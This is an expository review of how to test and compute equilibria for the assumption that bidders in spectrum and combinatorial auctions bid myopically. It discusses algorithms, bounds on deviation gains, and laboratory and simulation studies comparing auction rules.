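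This method works for any candidate strategies, including truthful ones, so an analyst can use it to test myopic bidding in a sealed-bid auction without computing an equilibrium. It requires risk-neutral bidders whose valuations are bounded and independent. Independence is doubtful for telecom firms that serve the same customers. When valuations are not independent, Bosshard and colleagues search a fine grid of valuations, which gives only a lower bound. They compared this bound with the one from the first method in eight auctions where both methods apply. The bounds were very close with 512 valuations and identical to machine precision with 8,192.

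In practice, the upper bound is slightly less certain than the theorem implies. Bosshard and colleagues estimate the best payoffs at the ends of each band by simulation and a numerical search, which could miss the best bid and make the reported bound too low. They use more simulations and a finer search for verification than for finding the equilibrium, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

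### Computing an equilibrium by repeated best responses

Bosshard and colleagues' algorithm starts with everyone bidding truthfully. It finds each bidder's best response at a few dozen valuations, fills in the bids between them, and moves each bidder's strategy part of the way towards that bidder's best response. It repeats this until the estimated gains are small and then calculates the bound.

Moving bids only part of the way toward the best response prevents them from swinging back and forth. In the two-auction example, the best response to myopic rivals is to bid zero in the first auction. If everyone bid zero, any bidder could win the first item for nothing by bidding slightly more, and bids would jump up again. Moving halfway from v to zero gives v/2, which happens to be the equilibrium.

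Bosshard and colleagues tested the algorithm on a sealed-bid auction with two items and three bidders, two of whom want one item each while the third wants both. In 800 runs on 16 versions of this auction, it typically took 107 seconds to find strategies from which a bidder could gain less than 0.00001 by deviating, when a single item is worth up to 1. The bids were always within 0.0039 of the equilibrium formulas that economists had derived. In one version, the algorithm at first disagreed with the published formula, and those economists confirmed that they had made a small mistake.

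A series of auctions is harder to solve. Different bids in the first auction can lead to infinitely many situations in the second. The analyst also can't simply solve the last auction and work backwards, because what bidders believe about each other by then depends on how they bid earlier. Thoma and colleagues handle both problems by dividing valuations into about 100 bands and having everyone in a band bid the same amount. An announced price can then lead to only finitely many beliefs. They solve the last auction once for each possible set of beliefs, use the resulting payoffs as continuation values in the auction before it, and continue back to the first.

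They also prove an upper bound on how much a bidder can gain by changing its bids throughout the series. The bound is the sum of the largest gains from changing the bid in one auction at a time, taken along the worst possible sequence of beliefs. If a bidder can gain at most 0.01 by changing its bid in the first auction and at most 0.02 in the second, it can gain at most 0.03 by changing both.

| Auctions in sequence | Core hours, first-price | Core hours, second-price |
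|---|---|---|
| 3 bidders, 2 items | 22 | 4 |
| 4 bidders, 3 items | 110 | 76 |
| 5 bidders, 4 items | 176 | 154 |

The worked example uses the second-price auctions with three bidders and two items. In all six cases, the typical distance between the computed bids and the known equilibrium was between 0.005 and 0.014, for valuations between 0 and 1. Many processors can share the work, so the wait is much shorter than the table suggests.

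### Computing an equilibrium by gradual improvement

Other algorithms avoid calculating best responses while they search. One is neural pseudogradient ascent, which Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues (2021) developed in *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions*. It represents each bidder's strategy by a small neural network that turns a valuation into a bid. The usual way of training such a network fails in a first-price auction. A small change in a losing bid doesn't change the payoff, and a small cut in a winning bid always raises it, so training drives all bids to zero. Heidekrüger and colleagues instead create 64 slightly altered copies of a network, simulate many auctions with each, and adjust the network towards the copies that earned more.

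They applied this method to a sealed-bid auction of eight items with six bidders, each interested in two packages. Bosshard and colleagues had designed this auction as a harder test than earlier algorithms had attempted. With first-price payments, the neural method took 81 minutes on one graphics processor, and the estimated average gain from deviating was less than 1 per cent of a bidder's payoff. An earlier version of the best-response algorithm had taken 54,384 core hours, but its largest estimated gain at any valuation was 0.0037, compared with 0.0109 for the neural method, so the neural method was faster but less accurate. Both estimates of the largest gain come from searches, so they are lower bounds on the true values.

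*Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner, 2023) replaces the continuous ranges of valuations and bids with grids, typically of 64 points each. A strategy is then a table giving the probability of each combination of valuation and bid. The main algorithm, dual averaging, keeps a running total of what each bid would have earned at each valuation and shifts probability towards the bids with higher totals. One version amounts to applying the multiplicative-weights rule from the previous section separately at each valuation.

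The grid makes the third step of the stability test easy. A bidder's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities in its own table, so the analyst can find its best deviation, and the exact gain from it within the grid, by solving a linear program. For several kinds of single-item auction, Bichler and colleagues prove that the gain in the original auction exceeds this figure by at most an amount proportional to the grid spacing. They have no such proof for multi-item auctions, although the method worked well there too. It solved versions of the two-item auction with three bidders in under a minute on a laptop, and often in a few seconds.

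Bichler and colleagues also show that if dual averaging converges, it converges to an equilibrium of the grid version. They offer this as a substitute for computationally demanding verification, but concede that nobody can confirm convergence from a finite number of steps. The deviation gain from the linear program is more useful for a stability test because it measures how far the current strategies are from equilibrium.

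None of these algorithms is certain to find an equilibrium in every auction, and theory suggests that no fast method will. The most encouraging result is for first-price auctions of one item in which all valuations are drawn independently from the same distribution. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for these auctions. When there is a fixed set of permitted bids, the algorithm starts with an estimate of the payoff of a bidder with the highest possible valuation, works down to find the valuation at which each lower bid takes over, and adjusts the estimate until the results are consistent. But *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that if valuations are correlated and both valuations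 and bids are discrete, even deciding whether there is an equilibrium without randomised bids is NP-hard. An algorithm may still succeed in a particular auction, so it makes sense to verify each answer.

A small deviation gain also doesn't guarantee accurate bids. In one of Heidekrüger and colleagues' tests, ten bidders with valuations averaging about 15 compete in a first-price auction. A bidder using the computed strategy against equilibrium rivals loses only 0.017, yet its bids typically differ from the equilibrium bids by 1.9. Most of the error is at low valuations, where a bidder almost never wins and has little reason to bid precisely. These errors do little harm in a first-price auction, but where losing bids set the price, an analyst should check that predicted prices stay the same as the deviation gain shrinks further.

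### Valuations that already assume myopia

The procedure's main weakness is circular reasoning. The analyst recovers valuations by assuming that bidders are myopic, then uses those valuations in a model where bidders look ahead.

Suppose the bidders in the two-auction example were forward-looking and already in equilibrium, bidding half their valuations in the first auction. The average price was 0.25 in both auctions. An analyst who assumes myopia treats the first bids as valuations, so the valuations appear to lie between 0 and 0.5. The stability test then shows that looking ahead would raise a myopic bidder's average payoff by 50 per cent, and the computed equilibrium has an average price of 0.125 in both auctions. The analyst wrongly concludes that the bidders paid twice as much as they should have because they failed to look ahead.

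One remedy is to recover the valuations again, using the continuation values from the computed equilibrium, and repeat until the valuations stop changing. In this example, losing the first auction is worth half a bidder's valuation in equilibrium. A bid of 0.4 in the first auction is first taken to mean a valuation of 0.4, so losing is worth 0.2 and the revised valuation is 0.6. Losing is then worth 0.3, which gives 0.7, and further rounds give 0.75, 0.775 and eventually 0.8, the true valuation. The computed equilibrium now matches both observed prices. In a larger auction, the process might not converge, or might converge to different valuations depending on where it starts. With enough data, it is safer to estimate continuation values directly from the bids, as the studies of highway contracts do.

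A large deviation gain could therefore mean either that the bidders were myopic and missed a profit, or that they looked ahead and the recovered valuations are wrong. As noted earlier, bids from the last auction can help distinguish these explanations.

A small gain from deviating doesn't prove myopia either. In the earlier clock auction, where two bidders each asked for one unit from the start and paid nothing, assuming myopia gives a lower bound of zero on the value of a unit. If valuations are set at that bound, neither bidder can gain by deviating, so the outcome passes the test. It is stable, but because both bidders, who value a first unit at 10, reduced their demand.

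### Valuations that are too low

Lower-bound valuations distort the test even if bidders were myopic. Suppose a firm wins two blocks in a clock auction at a price of 10 each, and values them at 25 and 18. Its payoff is 43 − 20 = 23. If it had asked for only one block, the price would have stopped at 6 and its payoff would have been 19, which is 4 less. But the bids show only that each block is worth at least 10. If the test uses 10 as the value of each block, reducing demand appears to raise the firm's payoff from 0 to 4, so the test wrongly finds a profitable deviation.

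Recovered valuations can also be too low, which makes a firm appear to lose little by giving up a block and gain little by winning another. A test based on these valuations will tend to find too much demand reduction and too few reasons to bid aggressively.

The best remedy is to repeat the test with high valuations, and with several sets in between, to see whether the result changes. Bids often give an upper limit on a firm's valuation of something it stopped bidding for, but not of what it won. For what it won, the limit has to come from elsewhere, such as the firm's expected revenue from the licence. The analyst could also raise all the valuations until simulated auction revenue matches actual revenue, since the Canadian simulations fell 6 to 10 per cent short. This mainly corrects the valuations of firms whose bids set the prices, and reveals little about how much more the winners would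 have paid.

Jalili Shani and colleagues also smoothed the bids before recovering valuations, which may have removed some strategic behaviour, so the analyst should compare the computed equilibrium with the original bids in the fourth step.

### Unknown beliefs

The result of the test can depend on bidders' beliefs, and one auction reveals very little about them. Suppose a bidder in the two-auction example has a valuation of 1. If it believes that both rivals' valuations are between 0.9 and 1, bidding zero in the first auction doubles its expected payoff, from 0.033 to 0.067. If it believes that they are between 0 and 0.1, bidding zero adds the same 0.033 to an expected payoff of 0.933. That is an increase of less than 4 per cent, which might not justify the effort of looking ahead. A myopic bidder bids 1 in both cases, so its bids do not show which belief it held.

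An analyst can at least base the distribution on what bidders could have known. Before Canada's 2023 auction, firms had seen the results of the 2021 auction of nearby spectrum. During the auction, they saw total demand for each product after every round but not which firms had bid for it, so a multi-round model should let their beliefs change as demand falls. The analyst can then repeat the test with narrower and wider distributions and report gains in dollars and as a share of the payoff.

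### Several equilibria

If the computed equilibrium differs from the observed outcome, the bidders may have been playing a different equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues study a procurement auction that has many equilibria. Two suppliers each bid for the whole contract and for half of it, and splitting the work would cost less. In one equilibrium a single supplier still wins the whole contract, while in many others the suppliers split it at a high price.

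An auction that Thoma and colleagues solve also seems to have more than one equilibrium. Items A and B sell one after the other in second-price auctions. One bidder wants only the pair and faces a different rival for each item. In the computed equilibrium, a pair bidder with a valuation above 1.1 bids its full valuation for A alone, which can be optimal only if the rival for A holds back its own bids. In another equilibrium, both rivals bid their valuations, which are uniform between 0 and 1, and the pair bidder allows for the cost of B. Since B costs 0.5 on average, a pair bidder with a valuation of 1.2 then bids 0.7 for A instead of 1.2. The verification step gives a deviation gain of at most 0.00015 for the computed equilibrium, but an analyst can't infer from a small gain which equilibrium real bidders would choose.

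Starting the algorithm from several strategies may reveal other equilibria. Bosshard and colleagues start from truthful bidding because they expect it to lead to the equilibria most likely to occur in practice. For the same reason, straightforward bidding is a natural starting point for a test of myopia. The analyst can also avoid choosing an equilibrium by estimating the strategies bidders used and calculating the deviation gains from those strategies. The analyst can then tell whether the observed behaviour was close to some equilibrium without finding every equilibrium.

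### Has anyone run the full test?

No published study seems to have taken valuations recovered from a large spectrum auction through all four steps, but several have carried out parts of the procedure. D'Eon and co-authors computed approximate equilibria of small clock auctions and compared them with myopic bidding. Thoma and colleagues cite earlier work that used reinforcement learning to measure how far rivals could exploit truthful bidding. Pacaud, Bechler and Coupechoux checked whether bidders in simulated spectrum auctions would gain by switching strategies, but they allowed switches only among a few bidding programs, so the gains they found are lower bounds.

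The closest example with real firms is a study of Texas electricity auctions by Hortaçsu, Luco and co-authors, who compared each firm's profit with what its best response would have earned. They avoided the circularity because they didn't need to infer the firms' costs from bids. The auctions had only one round, though, so the firms missed profits by misjudging rivals, not by failing to look ahead.

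## Measuring what the myopic assumption costs

Myopia, whether real or wrongly assumed, can do harm in three ways. A myopic bidder earns less than it could. An analyst who wrongly assumes that bidders are myopic misestimates their valuations or the seller's revenue. A designer who relies on that analysis may choose the wrong auction rules. Any of these effects can be large while the others are small, so they need separate measurements.

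### Three costs

A bidder that really is myopic forgoes the extra profit it could earn by looking ahead, which is its deviation gain. The analyst's and designer's losses come from assuming myopia when bidders behave differently. A large deviation gain therefore does not prove that a myopic model forecasts badly, since the forecast may be right if bidders keep missing the profit.

For an analyst, the harm from assuming myopic bidders is the error in an estimate, such as the 50 per cent overstatement of revenue in the earlier sale of two items to three bidders. A designer loses revenue only if the error leads to choosing a worse set of rules, which depends on how the error varies between sets of rules. Suppose a myopic model predicts revenue of 100 under rule A and 95 under rule B, and the true figures are 80 and 90. The designer chooses A and earns 10 less than under B. If the true figures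 were 80 and 75, both forecasts would be 20 too high, but the designer would still choose the better rule.

### Why fitting past auctions is not enough

A model that fits past auctions can still mislead because, as with Canada's proposed coverage commitments, new rules may reward different behaviour.

The old records may also contain no evidence about the rule in question. Suppose a regulator wants to change what happens when two bidders try to drop licences in the same round. If that rarely happened in past auctions, a model could reproduce every price and winner without being tested on a single relevant case. Bidders may even have avoided dropping licences in the same round because of the old rule, in which case the new rule would change how often they do so.

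### What a straightforward bidder gives up

The bidder's cost is easiest to calculate when its rivals bid straightforwardly. Zeroual, Akian and colleagues (2025) calculate it in *Optimal Strategy against Straightforward Bidding in Clock Auctions* for an auction modelled on France's 2020 sale of 5G spectrum. Identical licences sell at one rising price, bidders see total demand after each round, and no bidder may increase its demand.

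A bidder that knew its rivals' valuations would do best to find, for each number of licences, the lowest price at which its rivals leave that many, and then ask for the most profitable number from the start. Suppose three licences are for sale and the price rises from 0 in steps of 1. The bidder values its first licence at 12, its second at 8 and its third at 6. Its rivals together would pay 9 for one licence, 7 for another and 4 for a third. The bidder can have one licence at a price of 4, for a payoff of 8, or two at a price of 7 each, for a payoff of 6. A straightforward bidder ends up with two and gives up a quarter of the possible payoff.

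A bidder that doesn't know its rivals' valuations has to decide how many licences to ask for as the auction proceeds. After the round at a price of 4, it sees that its rivals want two licences. At 5, it can ask for one licence and be sure of earning 7. It can also ask for two, which earns it 10 if a rival gives up a licence at that price. If no rival does, the bidder can drop to one licence at 6 and earn 6. Asking for two is worthwhile if the chance of a rival giving up a licence is above one in four.

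In general, such a bidder would have to keep revising its beliefs about every rival's valuation. Zeroual and colleagues show that it can avoid this if the rivals' current demand predicts their next move as well as their full demand history would. Under a further condition on the probabilities, they prove that the bidder's expected payoff does not fall if its rivals stop bidding straightforwardly, so the calculated payoff is a minimum and more useful to a real bidder. *Dynamics of multidimensional Simple Clock Auctions* (2025) extends the calculation to several products, using a simplified version of Australia's 2017 spectrum auction with two operators and two kinds of spectrum.

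### The cost of bidding only for what one wants

Bidders can also lose money by bidding only for packages they want, which Bosshard and Seuken (2020), in *The Cost of Simple Bidding in Combinatorial Auctions*, call simple bidding. They study sealed-bid auctions in which bidders can name a price for any package. Simple bidding is not myopia, because these auctions have no later round to consider, but a straightforward bidder misses the same opportunities because it never asks for items that are worthless to it.

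In one example, two goods are for sale. Bidder 1 wants only the first good and values it at either 1.2 or 0, with equal probability. Bidder 2 wants only the second and values it at either 0.8 or 0. Bidder 3 values the pair at 1 and bids that amount. Winners pay prices close to Vickrey prices, raised where necessary so that no group of losers has offered the seller more than the winners pay. Bidder 3 loses ties.

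With simple bids, bidders 1 and 2 each bid 0.5 when their valuations are high. They win only if both valuations are high, and each then pays 0.5. When bidder 1's valuation is high, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If it raised its bid to 1, it would win even if bidder 2 did not bid, but it would pay 0.75 whenever bidder 2 did. Its expected payoff would fall to 0.325.

Bidder 1 can raise its expected payoff to 0.45 by keeping its bid of 0.5 for the first good and adding a bid of 1 for the pair. The auctioneer accepts the bid for the pair only when bidder 2 bids nothing, so bidder 1 pays the high price only when it has to. The seller's expected revenue also rises, from 0.50 to 0.625, and the goods always go to the bidders who value them most.

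Bosshard and Seuken prove that in a class of similar auctions, no equilibrium consists only of simple bids. They also construct auctions in which the best set of bids earns a bidder exponentially more than the best simple bid as the number of goods grows. This shows that a stability test limited to packages the bidder wants can miss profitable deviations. Bidders may not lose this much in equilibrium, though, because the construction fixes the rivals' bids in a pattern chosen to make the gain large.

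### A rule change that myopia ranks wrongly

*Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown, provides the clearest measurement of what a designer loses by assuming that bidders are myopic. It compares two ways of processing requests to drop licences in a clock auction.

To avoid leaving licences unsold, the auctioneer rejects any request that would push demand for a product below supply. If several bidders ask to drop licences at once, the processing order matters. In Canada's 3500 MHz auction, the auctioneer put the bidders in random order and processed each bidder's whole request in turn, a rule called drop-by-bidder. Under the alternative, drop-by-licence, the auctioneer splits the requests into single licences and processes those in random order.

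The test auction has two bidders, one full licence and four partial licences. Each partial licence has 60 per cent of the full licence's bandwidth. The test starts midway through the auction, after both bidders have asked for three partial licences for several rounds. A partial licence now costs $7.72 million and the full licence $12 million, so the full licence costs less per unit of bandwidth. Each bidder must decide whether to ask for the full licence in place of two partial ones.

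If both bidders try to switch, the auctioneer can accept only two of the four drops. Under drop-by-bidder, one bidder switches completely, the other keeps its three partial licences, and the auction ends. Under drop-by-licence, there is a two-thirds chance that each bidder drops one licence. Neither then has enough spare eligibility points to take the full licence, which remains unsold. A half-completed switch can leave a bidder much worse off, because extra licences are worth most to each bidder when its holdings are near a critical amount of spectrum.

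D'Eon and colleagues drew 25 sets of valuations. In each set, a bidder has one, two, three, five or seven equally likely types, and each type is a different list of valuations for the possible bundles. A bidder knows its own type but not its rival's. Two learning algorithms then played the auction repeatedly. A version of counterfactual regret minimisation records how much better each alternative bid would have done in every situation, while proximal policy optimisation trains a neural network to favour bids that earned more. Each algorithm ran ten times for every combination of valuation set and rule, for a total of 1,000 runs.

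After training, they replaced each strategy with its most likely bid in every situation, which let them calculate the deviation gains exactly. They discarded the 24 runs in which the gains summed to more than 0.1. Of the 976 they kept, 904 had reached an exact equilibrium, with no deviation gains.

With one type, bidders knew each other's valuations and could usually avoid switching together, so the two rules produced the same revenue and auction length in most games. With two types, the results were mixed. With three or more, drop-by-licence could produce longer auctions and more revenue. Bidders under that rule avoided switching in the same round in every equilibrium, and in many games prices kept rising while they did so. Straightforward bidders ignored the danger of switching together and behaved identically under both rules. With these bidders, drop-by-licence often left a licence unsold,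 which lowered revenue.

| Model | Longer auctions | More revenue | Higher total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bidders, equilibrium, three or more types | Drop-by-licence | Drop-by-licence | Drop-by-bidder |
| Two bidders, straightforward, seven types | No difference | Drop-by-bidder | Drop-by-bidder |
| Three bidders, learned strategies | Drop-by-bidder | Drop-by-bidder | Drop-by-bidder |

In the two-bidder auction, a designer who assumed myopia would therefore choose the wrong rule for revenue but the right one for total value, although partly for the wrong reason. The equilibrium results show only what can happen, because many games had several equilibria and the rules differed little in some of them.

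Straightforward bidding was close to stable in only some of the games. In the seven-type games, the two bidders' deviation gains summed to between 0.18 and 3.10, apparently in millions of dollars, like the prices. At the lower end, the sum is 1.5 per cent of the price of the full licence, so a bidder might reasonably choose not to look ahead. At the upper end, it is about a quarter of that price, and at least one bidder could gain half the sum or more by deviating.

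The ranking did not hold in a larger auction. D'Eon and colleagues added a third bidder and a fifth partial licence, and raised the price increment from 5 to 20 per cent. Drop-by-bidder then produced longer auctions, more revenue and higher total value. They suggest that all three bidders could safely try to switch under that rule, which kept competition going into the next round. But they changed several features at once, so the cause is uncertain. They could calculate the deviation gains for only 46 of the 100 runs of the more reliable algorithm, where they never exceeded 0.03.

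The study therefore gives no general reason to prefer either rule. It shows that assuming myopia can reverse a revenue ranking, and that shrinking an auction to make it solvable might also reverse one. The auction also starts from a position that bidders might not have reached in equilibrium.

### When straightforward simulations predict people well

A myopic model may still predict real bidders well, because people do not bid by computing an equilibrium. Kagel, Lien and Milgrom (2010) tested this with students at Ohio State University. The students bid in an early form of the combinatorial clock auction, which had package bids in every round but no final sealed-bid stage. Each auction had four or six items. One "global" bidder wanted all of them, and two "regional" bidders each wanted half.

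Before the experiment, the researchers simulated the auctions with bidders who asked only for the most profitable package in each round. They called a set of valuations easy if the simulated auctions always achieved the highest possible total value, and hard otherwise. The table shows the efficiency the students achieved, where 0 is the average random allocation and 100 is the best one. The last column is for a simultaneous ascending auction, in which students bid on each item separately.

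| Valuations | Efficiency, package auction | Package auctions reaching 100 | Efficiency, item-by-item auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four items, easy | 95.7 | 88.9% | 82.2 |
| Four items, hard | 91.5 | 35.4% | 92.9 |
| Six items, easy | 95.3 | 82.1% | 83.9 |
| Six items, hard | 92.4 | 40.0% | 90.9 |

The simulation results were a good guide to where the package auction would succeed. They would also have helped a designer choose a format, since the package auction was clearly better for easy valuations but not for hard ones. One reason the predictions were good is that students often behaved like the simulated bidders. When students bid, they included the most profitable package between 73 and 93 per cent of the time, depending on role and stage of the auction.

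The simulations were less useful for predicting revenue, which did not differ significantly between easy and hard valuations in the package auction. Kagel and colleagues had chosen the valuations to test efficiency, so the comparison was not a fair test of revenue forecasts. They expected revenue to depend more on the details of how people bid.

A second experiment found cases where the simulations would have led a designer to choose the wrong format. In *Ascending prices and package bidding*, Kagel, Lien and Milgrom (2014) used valuations in which items were worth more together because the buyer paid a single shipping cost. For some six-item valuations, the best allocation split the items between the global bidder and at least one smaller bidder. In these cases, the simulated package auctions were 100 per cent efficient. With student bidders, the package auctions were only 86.8 per cent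 efficient, compared with 97.1 per cent for the item-by-item auction.

Foresight does not seem to be the main reason. Students often bid for the package that matched their role, such as all six items for the global bidder, even when a smaller package was more profitable. When Kagel and colleagues had simulated bidders ask for the two most profitable packages 40 per cent of the time, the average error in predicted efficiency fell from 12.4 to 8.6 percentage points. The new simulated bidders were still myopic, so part of the original error came from assuming that people attend to only one package.

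Other behaviour was more strategic. In the package auctions, 37 per cent of the smaller bidders' bids included items that were worthless to them. They usually stopped before winning such a package, and won one in only 3 of 572 cases. These bids could push up the price for the other small bidder, which helped the two together outbid the global bidder. A bidder who made them raised its own profit by about 1.4 per cent of the highest possible total value. The motive differs from the one in Bosshard and Seuken's example, but in both cases bidders who bid simply earn less than they could.

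Some students also gave up profitable bids early, which a straightforward bidder would never do. In one series, 18 of 96 auctions ended within ten rounds, after a student had remarked during training that bidders with low valuations might as well drop out early to help the others. Across the experiment, early endings lowered revenue by about 52 percentage points, measured against a competitive benchmark, but efficiency by only about 10. A simulation that assumes myopic bidding can therefore be far off on the seller's revenue even when its estimate of total value is roughly right.

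### A rule change that myopia ranks correctly

In a recent comparison by Rashid and colleagues, foresight changes the revenue forecast but not the recommendation. An app store must choose a starting quality score for new advertisements. With myopic advertisers, a starting score of 0.002 gives the highest total value, while a score of 0.1 gives about 32 per cent more revenue. The higher score often moves a newcomer into second place, which raises the price the established winner pays.

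They then repeated the analysis with forward-looking advertisers, and the main conclusions did not change. Very patient advertisers lowered revenue by about 9 per cent at the highest starting score considered. Even if revenue fell by 9 per cent at a score of 0.1 and not at all at 0.002, the higher score would still earn about 20 per cent more. The analyst's forecast would be too high, but it would still lead the app store to choose the better of the two scores.
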